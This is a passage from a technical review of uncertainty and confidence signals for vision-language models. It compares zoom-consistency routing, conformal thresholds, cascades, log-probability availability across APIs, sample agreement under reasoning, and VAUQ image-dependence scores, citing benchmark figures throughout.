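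Ranking each score among the same model's other scores would put any signal, including log-probabilities, on a common scale without labels. But the ranks would not reflect differences in accuracy between models. A click with the median score would get the same rank whether the model is right 90% of the time or half the time.

Clipping at the edge of the screen can make the program pick the wrong click when two models disagree. Suppose the target is at (100, 100) and one model hits it exactly both times, which gives a c of about 303. If the other model clicks a wrong item at (500, 500) both times, it gets a c of 0, and the program picks its click. If both models first click in the same place, the pipeline clips both crops identically, and two perfect second predictions get the same c. But models that start in the same place usually agree on the target, so it hardly matters which one the program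 picks.

### The routing experiment

Kim and Chelikavada tested the idea with a router that chose between KV-Ground-8B, the grounding specialist, and Qwen3.5-27B, the generalist. The router ran both models through the zoom pipeline on all 1,581 ScreenSpot-Pro tasks and, for each task, kept the click with the lower c.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Perfect choice between the two models | 85.1% |
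| Router, lower c | 80.9% |
| KV-Ground alone | 80.1% |
| KV-Ground for the first prediction, Qwen for the second | 78.7% |
| Midpoint of the two clicks | 75.7% |
| Qwen alone | 60.9% |

The router got 13 more tasks right than KV-Ground. It replaced a wrong click from KV-Ground with a right one from Qwen in 48 tasks and did the opposite in 35. McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, gives p = 0.19, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if the router were no better than KV-Ground. A perfect router would have gained the 79 tasks that only Qwen got right, so the actual gain is 16.5% of the maximum. The router also takes four runs per click instead of two.

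Kim and Chelikavada report that the router adapts to different applications, with a gain of 7.8 points on four Photoshop tasks and a loss of 4.5 points on two DaVinci tasks.

The condition for a router to help is simple. Switching from the stronger model to the weaker one changes the score only when exactly one of them is right, so

router's correct clicks = stronger model's correct clicks + gains − losses

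The router therefore improves on the stronger model only if gains exceed losses, which means that more than half of these switches must be right:

gains / (gains + losses) > 1/2

Here the share was 57.8% (48/83), which looks high compared with the base rate. Exactly one model was right in 462 tasks, and switching at random among those tasks would be right 17.1% of the time (79/462).

### The effect of unreadable answers

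The base rate is misleading because the router can't switch to Qwen's click when Qwen gives no readable coordinates, which happened in 484 outputs. If all of these count as wrong, Qwen was right on 88% of the other tasks, compared with 85% for KV-Ground. Qwen's overall accuracy of 60.9% would then be low mostly because of formatting, and the supposedly weaker model would be the more accurate one when its answers were readable.

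About 334 of KV-Ground's 383 solo successes were then on the unreadable tasks, which leaves only about 49 where the router had a choice. Random switches on those tasks would be right in 79 of 128 cases, or 62%, slightly better than the router's 57.8%. A program could also beat the router without any confidence signal by using Qwen's click whenever it is readable and KV-Ground's otherwise. It would be right on about 1,296 tasks (962 with Qwen's click and 334 with KV-Ground's), or 82.0%.

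This depends on how Kim and Chelikavada scored the unreadable outputs, which they don't say. About 58 of them had a readable first click, and some of those may have been counted as correct. Qwen's reported correlation fits an accuracy of 85% on the readable tasks better than 88%. If 85% is right, about 30 of the 58 were counted as correct, and the simple rule would score about 80.1%, a little below the router. These margins are too small to show whether comparing distances between models is worth doing.

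Phoulady and Phoulady's system avoids the comparison altogether, because only the shift in its main model's click determines whether it consults a second one.

### Why a promised error rate takes labelled data

A system that relies on one model's signal still needs a threshold, and you can't tell from the scores alone how many of the accepted clicks are wrong. MAI-UI-8B's average confidence was nearly the same on an easy benchmark and a hard one, although its error rate was about nine times as high on the hard one. Whether the signal is distance, digit probability or sample agreement, someone has to check a sample of clicks against known correct answers to estimate the error rate.

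Wang and colleagues use such a sample to set the threshold for SafeGround's uncertainty score. The user first chooses α, the highest acceptable error rate among the clicks that the program carries out. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of labelled tasks, and record each click's uncertainty and whether it was right.
2. Try each recorded uncertainty as a threshold. Count the clicks at or below it, n, and the wrong ones among them, X.
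3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the largest rate R at which X or fewer errors in n clicks would still have a probability of at least 5%.
4. Keep the highest threshold whose bound is no more than α. If no threshold qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

The bound in step 3 is easy to work out when there are no errors. The chance of n right clicks in a row is (1 − R)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives

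R = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 59 accepted clicks with no errors, R is 0.0495, so the error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. A sample of 58 is slightly too small. One error in the sample raises the number of clicks needed to 93, and two errors raise it to 124.

The published proof covers only a threshold fixed in advance, but the procedure tries many thresholds and keeps the most permissive one that passes. This makes a bad threshold more likely to pass by luck, though the effect may be small because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same clicks. A user could avoid this by choosing the threshold on half of the labelled tasks and computing the bound on the other half.

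### How well the limit held

Wang and colleagues randomly split ScreenSpot-Pro into calibration and test tasks 100 times. The average error rate among accepted clicks stayed below the chosen limit for every model they tested. This is encouraging, but the guarantee is about how often a single split exceeds the limit, which an average doesn't show.

The limits were also very loose. They ranged from 34% to 50% in the main experiment, and even a 34% limit allows about a third of accepted clicks to be wrong. GTA1-7B had no valid threshold at 34%, 38% or 42%.

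SafeGround's formula helps explain why strict error limits fail. Its uncertainty is at its minimum whenever at least nine of the ten sampled clicks land in one patch, so even the strictest threshold accepts all of these tasks together. If 30% of them are wrong, no threshold can guarantee an error rate below 30%, however many labelled tasks the user collects.

The guarantee assumes that future tasks resemble the calibration tasks, an assumption called exchangeability. Random splits of one benchmark satisfy it because both parts come from the same applications and annotators. On a real computer, a redesigned menu or a user who phrases instructions differently could raise the error rate, and the program would keep using the old threshold.

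### Passing doubtful clicks to a stronger model

Wang and colleagues used these thresholds to decide which of a small model's clicks to pass to Gemini 3 Pro, an arrangement called a cascade. They calibrated on 20% of the tasks and tested on the rest, where Gemini alone scored 53.28%. The table shows the best result for each small model across the five limits they tried:

| Small model | Alone | Best cascade | Limit used | Compared with Gemini alone |
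|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holo1.5-7B | 52.41% | 58.66% | 34% | +5.38 |
| GUI-Actor-2.5VL-7B | 45.69% | 55.18% | 34% | +1.90 |
| GUI-Actor-2VL-7B | 40.79% | 55.18% | 34% | +1.90 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41.58% | 54.70% | 38% | +1.42 |
| Holo1.5-3B | 45.45% | 53.44% | 34% | +0.16 |
| GTA1-7B | 46.88% | 53.12% | 46% | −0.16 |

Only the cascade with Holo1.5-7B clearly beats sending every task to Gemini. A gain of 1.9 points is about 24 tasks, and choosing the best of several limits after seeing the results makes the cascade look better than it is. For the other models, the main benefit is fewer calls to Gemini.

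Like the router, the cascade requires Gemini to be right on more than half of the deferred tasks that only one model gets right. But the cascade never compares the two models' scores, so they don't need a common scale.

The error limit covers only the clicks that the small model carries out. The best cascade was wrong on 41.3% of all tasks, above its limit of 34%, because Gemini handled the hardest tasks without a guarantee. Gemini may also have done worse because the prompt told it to answer in pixels and not on a scale from 0 to 1000. If so, the cascade's advantage would shrink with a format that suits Gemini better.

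### Which services provide log-probabilities

Commercial services have mostly stopped offering token probabilities for their strongest models, or never did.

| Models | Log-probabilities available? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Claude | No |
| Gemini 3 series | No |

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't support log-probabilities. The entry for GPT-6.2, released in November, doesn't mention them. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells programmers to remove log-probability settings from their requests unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra has a "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. OpenAI recommends Terra for precise computer use, so developers who can do without reasoning may still be able to use digit probabilities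 with it.

Partial access to token probabilities may not be enough to compute a confidence score. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users found that several models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token but often produced an error when asked for two or more alternatives. A sequence probability requires only the chosen tokens' probabilities, but entropy scores such as PACE also need the alternatives.

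*OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Anthropic's documentation for calling Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the log-probability setting as ignored and the matching response field as always empty.

Google added log-probabilities to Gemini and later removed them from some Gemini models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests which had worked for Gemini 3 and 3.1 suddenly failed. When the user J_Kvt asked about this on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a reply said that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended. The reply doesn't cover Gemini 4. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, although a user in the other thread had lost them for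 2.5 as well.

### Substitutes for missing probabilities

When a model doesn't provide log-probabilities, one substitute is to ask it how likely each answer is. Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, did this with multiple-choice questions about images. They compared the stated likelihoods with real log-probabilities for GPT-4o-mini, which does provide them, using 452 questions from five datasets. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.41. It was 0.66 on school science questions but only 0.06 on MMMU-Pro, a hard set with up to ten options per question. The highest correlation, 0.71, came from just 36 questions.

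Azad and colleagues call this moderate-to-strong agreement, which overstates an average of 0.41. This agreement also doesn't measure how well the stated likelihoods predict correct answers. They might do that better or worse than the real probabilities.

They then used the stated likelihoods to build prediction sets, which are lists of options meant to include the right answer 90% of the time. This also requires calibration, for which they used half of each dataset. A shorter list means the model is more certain. But GPT-4o-mini's published average list length is the same to two decimal places on all six datasets, and so is Claude Haiku 4.5's. When the lists were built from log-probabilities instead, GPT-4o-mini's average ranged from 1.8 options on one dataset to 8.0 on another, so the identical figures are probably a mistake in the table.

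Repeated sampling and zoom consistency both work with any service that returns click coordinates. This is probably a better argument for zoom consistency than comparability between models. However, Kim and Chelikavada tested zoom consistency only on open models with greedy decoding. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject any temperature below 1. If the clicks are random draws, c changes from one run to the next. It also depends on sampling temperature, as Kim and Chelikavada say log-probabilities do.

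## How do token probabilities and sample agreement compare when a model reasons in writing?

Many vision-language models write a reasoning trace before they answer. A model might describe a chart, do some arithmetic and reach a conclusion before giving its final answer in a word or two. Reasoning often raises accuracy on hard questions, but it makes the probabilities of the answer tokens much less useful as a confidence signal. In the main published comparison, token probabilities ranked answers better than sample agreement when models answered directly, but agreement nearly always ranked them better when models reasoned first.

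### Two readings of one sum

Let x be the image and question, r a reasoning trace and a an answer. The model can reach the same answer through many traces, so the probability of the answer is a sum over all of them:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes a particular trace, and the second is the probability of the answer given that trace. A token score computed on the answer uses only the second factor, for the one trace the model wrote. Sample agreement estimates the whole sum because each sample starts with a new trace.

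Suppose 60% of a model's traces lead to answer A and 40% to answer B, and each trace ends by giving its own answer a probability of 0.98. The token score is 0.98 whether the model answers A or B. If the remaining 0.02 goes to the other answer, the true probability of A is

0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02 ≈ 0.60

About six in ten samples will answer A, so agreement shows that the model could easily have answered differently. The token score doesn't.

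Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed majority voting over sampled traces to approximate this sum and pick a better answer. They also tried weighting each vote by the length-normalised probability of the whole output. With PaLM-540B, an older text model, the weighted vote scored 74.1% on a set of school maths problems and the plain vote scored 74.4%. The weights made little difference because the model gave its outputs similar probabilities.

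Agreement is only an estimate, and Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, split its error into two parts. Let p be the true probability of an answer, n the number of samples, and y either 1 (the answer is right) or 0 (it is wrong). The expected squared difference between agreement and y is

p(1 − p)/n + (p − y)²

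The first part is sampling noise, which shrinks as n grows. The second depends on the model, and extra samples don't change it. For answer A with ten samples, the noise is 0.024, while the second part is 0.16 if A is right and 0.36 if A is wrong. A model that usually reasons its way to the wrong answer will therefore have high agreement however many samples a user draws.

(The formula is for an answer fixed in advance. Sample agreement follows whichever answer gets the most votes, so with ten samples it averages about 0.65 in this example, and B wins the vote outright about one time in six.)

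### Direct answers of one token

Without a trace, the sum has only one term. If the answer is a single token, its probability is exactly what agreement tries to estimate, so sampling adds cost and noise but no information. (This assumes that the sampling settings leave the probabilities unchanged.)

Welch and colleagues tested this case on a version of MMMU-Pro that puts the question text inside the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B's direct answers were always one token long. Sequence probability had a PRR of 0.450, compared with 0.107 for agreement over ten samples.

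Ties in agreement probably explain much of the gap. The model answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error implies that agreement averaged about 0.91. Most questions must therefore have produced the same answer in all or nearly all ten samples, so agreement can't distinguish between those questions.

### Five models and four datasets

Welch and colleagues compared signals on four instruction-tuned models: Gemma3-4B, InternVL3-9B, and the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. Each model answered directly and then again with a prompt to think step by step. They also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason without being asked. The datasets were MMMU-Pro, the pet breeds, MathVista (maths questions about charts and diagrams) and OK-VQA (photograph-based questions that require outside knowledge). They computed token scores from the final answer,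 not the reasoning trace, and measured agreement over ten samples.

These are the PRRs for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Dataset and signal | Direct answer | Prompted reasoning | Thinking version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista, sequence probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| MathVista, agreement | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro, sequence probability | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| MMMU-Pro, agreement | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
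| OK-VQA, sequence probability | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| OK-VQA, agreement | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Pet breeds, sequence probability | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Pet breeds, agreement | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, prompted reasoning raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4% but halved the PRR of sequence probability. The Thinking version was 80.3% accurate, but its sequence probability was almost useless as a confidence signal. The reported correlations convert to sequence-probability AUROCs of about 0.67 for direct answers, 0.61 with prompted reasoning and 0.46 for the Thinking version.

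Across four instruction-tuned models and four datasets, sequence probability had a higher PRR than agreement in all 16 model-dataset pairs when the models answered directly. Prompting the models to reason lowered the PRR of sequence probability in all 16 pairs, and agreement then had the higher PRR in 15. The exception was Qwen3-VL-32B on OK-VQA, where sequence probability had a PRR of 0.394 and agreement had 0.346.

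The two signals don't always score the same answer, because sequence probability applies to one generated answer and agreement applies to the answer that won the vote. The winning answer was right slightly more often (73.6% against 70.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista with prompted reasoning), but differences this small are unlikely to explain gaps as large as 0.219 against 0.684.

Reasoning raised the PRR of sample agreement for all four models on MathVista, MMMU-Pro and OK-VQA, but lowered it for all four on pet breeds. Naming a breed depends mostly on seeing the animal correctly, so written reasoning can add little. For Qwen3-VL-8B, prompted reasoning also lowered accuracy on this task by about three percentage points. A user who only needs the breed would do better to ask for a direct answer and use its token probabilities, which ranked answers better than any signal did with reasoning.

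Drawing several samples doesn't help if the score doesn't measure whether they agree. Welch and colleagues also tested sampled sequence entropy, which averages the negative log-probabilities of the ten sampled answers. In the example with answers A and B, every sample has a probability of 0.98, so this entropy is close to zero despite the 60–40 split. On MathVista, its PRR was 0.279 with prompted reasoning and 0.036 for the Thinking version. On MMMU-Pro with the Thinking version, its PRR was higher than that of agreement (0.556 versus 0.455), although agreement had the higher Spearman correlation.

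Agreement also became better calibrated with reasoning. Its calibration error fell in all 16 cases, while sequence probability's error rose in most. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, agreement's error fell from 0.242 to 0.135.

The drawback of sample agreement is the extra compute, because every sample needs its own trace. On MathVista, Qwen3-VL-8B's direct answers averaged 1.5 tokens. Its traces averaged 168 tokens when it was prompted to reason, and the Thinking version's traces averaged 1,373, so ten samples from the Thinking version take nearly 14,000 tokens per question. Drawing fewer samples reduces the compute but weakens the signal.

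### Removing the answer from the trace

Welch and colleagues attribute the decline in token scores to what they call implicit answer conditioning. As the trace approaches a conclusion, the answer becomes easy to predict from the text before it. The final token probabilities then measure how well the answer fits the trace, and it fits about equally well whether the trace is right or wrong. In one example, the correct length is 2 inches, but the trace converges on 3 inches. The probability of "3 inches" rises during the trace and ends higher than it was without reasoning.

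On MathVista, the probability of the eventual answer rose at nearly the same rate in traces that ended correctly and in those that ended wrongly. The ranking probably gets worse because probabilities can't exceed 1, since an equal rise alone wouldn't harm it. As the probabilities approach 1, the differences between easy and hard questions shrink, and the small differences that remain may reflect wording more than difficulty.

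To test the explanation, they took the traces that mentioned the predicted answer, masked every exact mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer after the altered trace. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens instead. The table gives the PRR of Qwen3-VL-8B's sequence probability. The first row is for the model's direct answers to the same questions.

| Text before the answer | OK-VQA | MathVista |
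|---|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Trace with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer in the reasoning trace recovered 94% of the lost PRR, far more than random masking did. This is strong evidence that an answer becomes predictable simply because it appears in the trace.

The MathVista results are less clear. Masking recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and the Spearman correlation barely moved, from 0.043 to 0.055. Random masking made the ranking worse than chance, so removing parts of a calculation seems to be harmful in itself. A mathematical trace can also determine the answer without stating it. If the last line is "12 divided by 4", masking every 3 won't make the answer hard to predict.

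Welch and colleagues used masking only to find the cause, but it might also work as a confidence signal for short factual answers. It requires one extra pass over the trace, which takes much less compute than writing ten traces. The user would need access to the model's probabilities, and the trace would have to mention the answer in a form that software can find.

Confidence was lower after longer traces, so trace length doesn't explain the inflated probabilities. Confidence was higher after traces with more repetition, even among wrong answers. In a more extreme test on 200 MathVista questions, Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned and answered several times in one conversation. After the first round, its answers had probabilities close to 1, since it could mostly repeat what it had already written.

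Digit scores such as PACE could have the same weakness when a model reasons before it clicks. If the model has already chosen "Save as" in its reasoning trace, the digits only give that button's location, and their entropy may be low even though the user wanted "Save".

### Reading the trace for uncertainty

Answer tokens lose more information in some models than in others. Singal (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, tested four models on 1,000 yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. Among the "yes" answers, the entropy of the answer tokens separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.899 for Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning and 0.492 for its Thinking version. The AUROC was 0.716 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, another model trained to reason. Singal says the signal did not collapse in GLM, but the test didn't include a version of GLM that answers directly, so reasoning may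 have made its answer entropy less informative too.

If the model resolves its uncertainty while writing the trace, that uncertainty may show in the probabilities of the trace's tokens. Average entropy over the trace had an AUROC of 0.647 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and 0.759 for GLM, better than answer entropy in both cases. Both figures are rough, and Qwen's rests on only 34 wrong "yes" answers and could be off by about 0.1 in either direction. On a separate set of 97 questions with free-form answers, trace entropy had an AUROC of 0.733 for Qwen, while answer entropy was slightly below chance at 0.467.

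Trace length also predicted errors, and measuring it doesn't require token probabilities. Over all of Qwen's yes and no answers to the object questions, length had an AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.636 for trace entropy and 0.554 for answer entropy. But harder tasks generally produce longer traces, so a length threshold chosen on one benchmark worked badly on another.

Singal combined trace length with a rule that discards responses without a clear yes or no. This raised the Thinking version's accuracy from 71.0% to 93.8% on the 62.7% of questions it still answered. The discard rule alone raised accuracy to 91.1%. The version without reasoning reached 96.7% on a similar share of questions, using answer entropy. For simple questions about what is in a picture, switching reasoning off may be better than trying to improve the confidence signal.

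Work on text models also suggests looking at token probabilities earlier in the output. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) finds that, on maths questions, token scores have lower calibration error when they cover the whole reasoning sequence than when they cover only the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) notes that answer probabilities can be heavily saturated after a long trace. Its researchers cut the trace at 95% of its length, requested an immediate one-token answer and read the probabilities there. They then fitted a temperature on labelled data, so their full method isn't training-free.

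Zhou and colleagues combine probability with agreement by adding up the probabilities of all the distinct sampled traces that lead to the same answer, then discarding answers whose total is very low. On four sets of text-only maths problems, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary voting with at least 50% fewer samples.

### Self-reported confidence

In the tests by Welch and colleagues, self-reported confidence was sometimes the best signal. With prompted reasoning on MathVista, Qwen3-VL-32B's self-reports had a PRR of 0.711, compared with 0.501 for agreement. Qwen3-VL-8B's self-reports were also the best signal on that dataset when it answered directly (0.473), and on pet breeds when it reasoned. But Gemma3-4B's self-reports had a PRR of only 0.083 on MathVista with reasoning, and those from the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B had only 0.112 on MMMU-Pro. As with P(True) on clicks,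 a user can't assume that self-reported confidence works for a new model.

The confidence scores that models write out are often too high as well. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, found calibration errors above 0.25 in most of their tests of ordinary and text-reasoning models. OpenAI's o3, which can use images within its reasoning, had an error of 0.047 on MMMU-Pro, compared with 0.321 for GPT-4.1. This comparison covers only calibration, not how well the scores rank answers.

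A rating given after a long trace might be expected to reflect the quality of the reasoning, but it mostly doesn't. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested this in three main ways on Qwen3-VL-4B, which rated its answers from 0 to 10:

- They swapped parts of the trace for different text. In about 40% of the comparisons with a different description of the image, the distribution of ratings hardly changed. A different chain of reasoning mattered more, and left the ratings nearly unchanged in only 18–23%.
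- They hid parts of the trace from the model. Ratings fell modestly as the hidden share grew to 75%, then rose again when the whole trace was hidden.
- They compared ratings before and after phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". In 78.5% of cases, the rating moved by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

This fits Welch and colleagues' finding that self-reports, unlike token scores, don't rise as the trace repeats its answer. The self-reported rating depends little on the trace, so repetition doesn't inflate it, but it can also fail to reflect a mistake that is obvious from the trace.

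A rating can still rank answers well without depending on the trace, perhaps because it reflects how hard the question is. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of the same model that other researchers had trained to give calibrated ratings. Its ratings had an average AUROC of 0.764 over ten benchmarks, although hiding the whole trace barely changed the average rating. Without that training, the model's ratings averaged an AUROC of 0.537, little better than chance.

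Combining self-reports with agreement looks more promising than choosing between them. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three text models on 17 tasks, with stated confidence averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer. The table shows the average AUROCs:

| Signal | Maths | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
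|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of both, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining agreement with the model's stated confidence over two samples worked better than using either signal alone over eight. Agreement over two samples can only be 0.5 or 1, so many answers tie, and stated confidence helps separate them. The combination is an equally weighted average, so it needs no training, but these results are for text models and may not carry over to vision-language models whose stated confidence is close to chance.

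Token probabilities can also be combined with a model's self-reported confidence. In *Instinct vs. Reflection*, Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that the two often differ on multiple-choice questions about images, and used the size of the difference as a further signal. They combined the signals using weights fitted on labelled answers, so the resulting score needs calibration data.

### Distance from the trace to the answer

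A trace can also provide a signal through its meaning. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, tested this on text-only multiple-choice questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, neither of which had to supply token probabilities. The basic version works as follows:

1. The model reasons about the question four times without seeing the answer options.
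2. Software cuts each trace into overlapping windows of 30 words, and a separate embedding model turns each window and each option into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The software measures the distance from the second-to-last window to every option, averages it over the four traces and picks the nearest option.
4. A formula converts the distances into a confidence score, which is higher when the chosen option is much nearer than the others.

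This score alone had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.82 on two sets of difficult questions, one medical and one scientific. The researchers then combined a geometric score with the model's self-rating and a measure of whether the right answer was among the candidates that another model proposed. Across six pairs of model and benchmark, the combination had a median AUROC of 0.78 with four samples, compared with 0.71 for agreement among eight samples. The combination used fewer samples, but the total cost was similar because it also called other models.

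The method isn't training-free, although the paper says it needs no supervised calibrators. The slope in the step 4 formula and the logistic regression used for the combined score are both fitted to labelled data, so part of the method's advantage over plain agreement may come from the labels.

The difference between windows supports the explanation Welch and colleagues give for token scores. On the science questions, an option was more likely to be right when the text in the second-to-last window was close to it. In the last window, the fitted relationship reversed for both models. By then the text is usually stating the model's choice, so it is close to that option whether or not the choice is correct.

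Boubnovski Martell and colleagues didn't test questions about images. On such questions, a trace could start from a misread chart and still move steadily towards one answer, and its geometry would look the same as a correct trace's.

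## Does measuring how much an answer depends on the image help?

A vision-language model can give a confident answer that hardly depends on the image. Bananas are usually yellow, so a model may answer "yellow" with a high probability even if the banana in the image is green. The probability doesn't show whether the confidence comes from the image or from language patterns learned in training. Several signals measure how much an answer depends on the image. They help most when the image contradicts the usual answer, but they can't show that the model read the image correctly.

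### When the picture contradicts the usual answer

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *VAUQ* using ViLP, a dataset that pairs the same question with different images. A model could guess the answer for a factual image from the text and common knowledge, but it has to use the image when it is counterfactual. The AUROC of average token entropy fell from 0.832 on factual images to 0.484 on counterfactual ones for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older open model, and from 0.684 to 0.445 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Self-reported confidence and two signals based on repeated sampling also got much worse on counterfactual images.

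### How VAUQ works

VAUQ (vision-aware uncertainty quantification) tests whether an answer becomes less certain when the model loses access to the most relevant parts of the image:

1. The model writes its answer, and software averages the token entropy over the answer to get H(full).
2. The software adds up the attention from the answer's tokens to each image patch over a range of middle and later layers. The patches with the highest totals form the core region.
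3. It blocks attention to the core region and recomputes the average entropy for the same answer, which gives H(masked). This takes another pass through the model but no new answer.
4. The image-information score, IS, is the difference between the two entropies.
5. The final score subtracts a multiple of IS from the original entropy, so a lower score means more confidence.

IS = H(masked) − H(full)

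uncertainty = H(full) − α × IS

Park and colleagues set α to 0.6 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on ViLP. With that value, three invented answers would score as follows:

| Answer | H(full) | H(masked) | IS | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, hardly uses the core region | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Confident, depends on the core region | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.80 | −0.18 |
| Less confident, depends on the core region | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

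Entropy alone can't separate the first two answers, and it ranks the third last. VAUQ ranks the first answer last.

The choice of region to mask matters somewhat. VisualCoT, a dataset covering documents, charts and photographs, includes boxes around the evidence for each answer. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, masking those boxes gave an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.778 for masking the core region, 0.752 for removing the whole image and 0.733 for masking random patches.

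### VAUQ against the other signals

Park and colleagues compared VAUQ with eight other signals on four models and four datasets. The other signals include perplexity, self-reported confidence, and two based on repeated sampling, semantic entropy and VL-Uncertainty. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. VL-Uncertainty does the same after altering the image and rewording the question. Among the datasets, MM-Vet has open-ended questions, and CV-Bench has multiple-choice questions about counting, depth and position.

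| Model and dataset | Perplexity | Self-report | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | VAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, ViLP | 0.546 | 0.563 | 0.637 | 0.556 | 0.770 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MM-Vet | 0.793 | 0.717 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VisualCoT | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.751 | 0.652 | 0.778 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, CV-Bench | 0.603 | 0.576 | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.732 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, ViLP | 0.542 | 0.524 | 0.635 | 0.586 | 0.695 |
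| LLaVA-1.5-13B, MM-Vet | 0.813 | 0.672 | 0.864 | 0.859 | 0.886 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, VisualCoT | 0.637 | 0.544 | 0.757 | 0.777 | 0.802 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, CV-Bench | 0.646 | 0.554 | 0.662 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ViLP | 0.550 | 0.553 | 0.520 | 0.579 | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MM-Vet | 0.766 | 0.519 | 0.601 | 0.697 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VisualCoT | 0.560 | 0.547 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.680 |
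| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CV-Bench | 0.648 | 0.563 | 0.509 | 0.697 | 0.698 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, ViLP | 0.553 | 0.487 | 0.642 | 0.674 | 0.652 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, MM-Vet | 0.675 | 0.594 | 0.704 | 0.757 | 0.758 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, VisualCoT | 0.623 | 0.547 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.772 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, CV-Bench | 0.664 | 0.601 | 0.737 | 0.720 | 0.747 |

VAUQ had the highest AUROC of all nine signals in 14 of the 16 cases, but its median lead over the best alternative was only about 0.02. The 0.133 lead that Park and colleagues highlight, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on ViLP, is by far the largest.

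The comparison with perplexity overstates what the image adds, because VAUQ is built on entropy and the table has no column for entropy alone. For Qwen and InternVL on MM-Vet and VisualCoT, α was only 0.1, so the score was mostly entropy. The image term still made some difference. For InternVL on VisualCoT, masking the core region gave an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.740 for masking random patches.

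ViLP is the one dataset where they separated the two parts:

| Signal | LLaVA, factual | LLaVA, counterfactual | Qwen, factual | Qwen, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.832 | 0.484 | 0.684 | 0.445 |
| Image-information score | 0.609 | 0.752 | 0.565 | 0.630 |
| VAUQ | 0.836 | 0.704 | 0.681 | 0.601 |

Adding the image term to entropy changed almost nothing on the factual images. On the counterfactual ones, entropy alone was useless and adding the image term made it useful, but the image term did better by itself. How much VAUQ helps therefore depends on how often images contradict expectations, and half of the images in this test were designed to.

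VAUQ also involves some calibration. Park and colleagues chose α and the size of the core region for each model and dataset on held-out validation data, and the best values varied widely (α from 0.1 to 2, and the region from 20% to 80% of the image). The settings transferred between datasets in at least one case, where LLaVA-1.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.723 on CV-Bench with settings chosen on MM-Vet, compared with 0.732 with settings chosen on CV-Bench itself.

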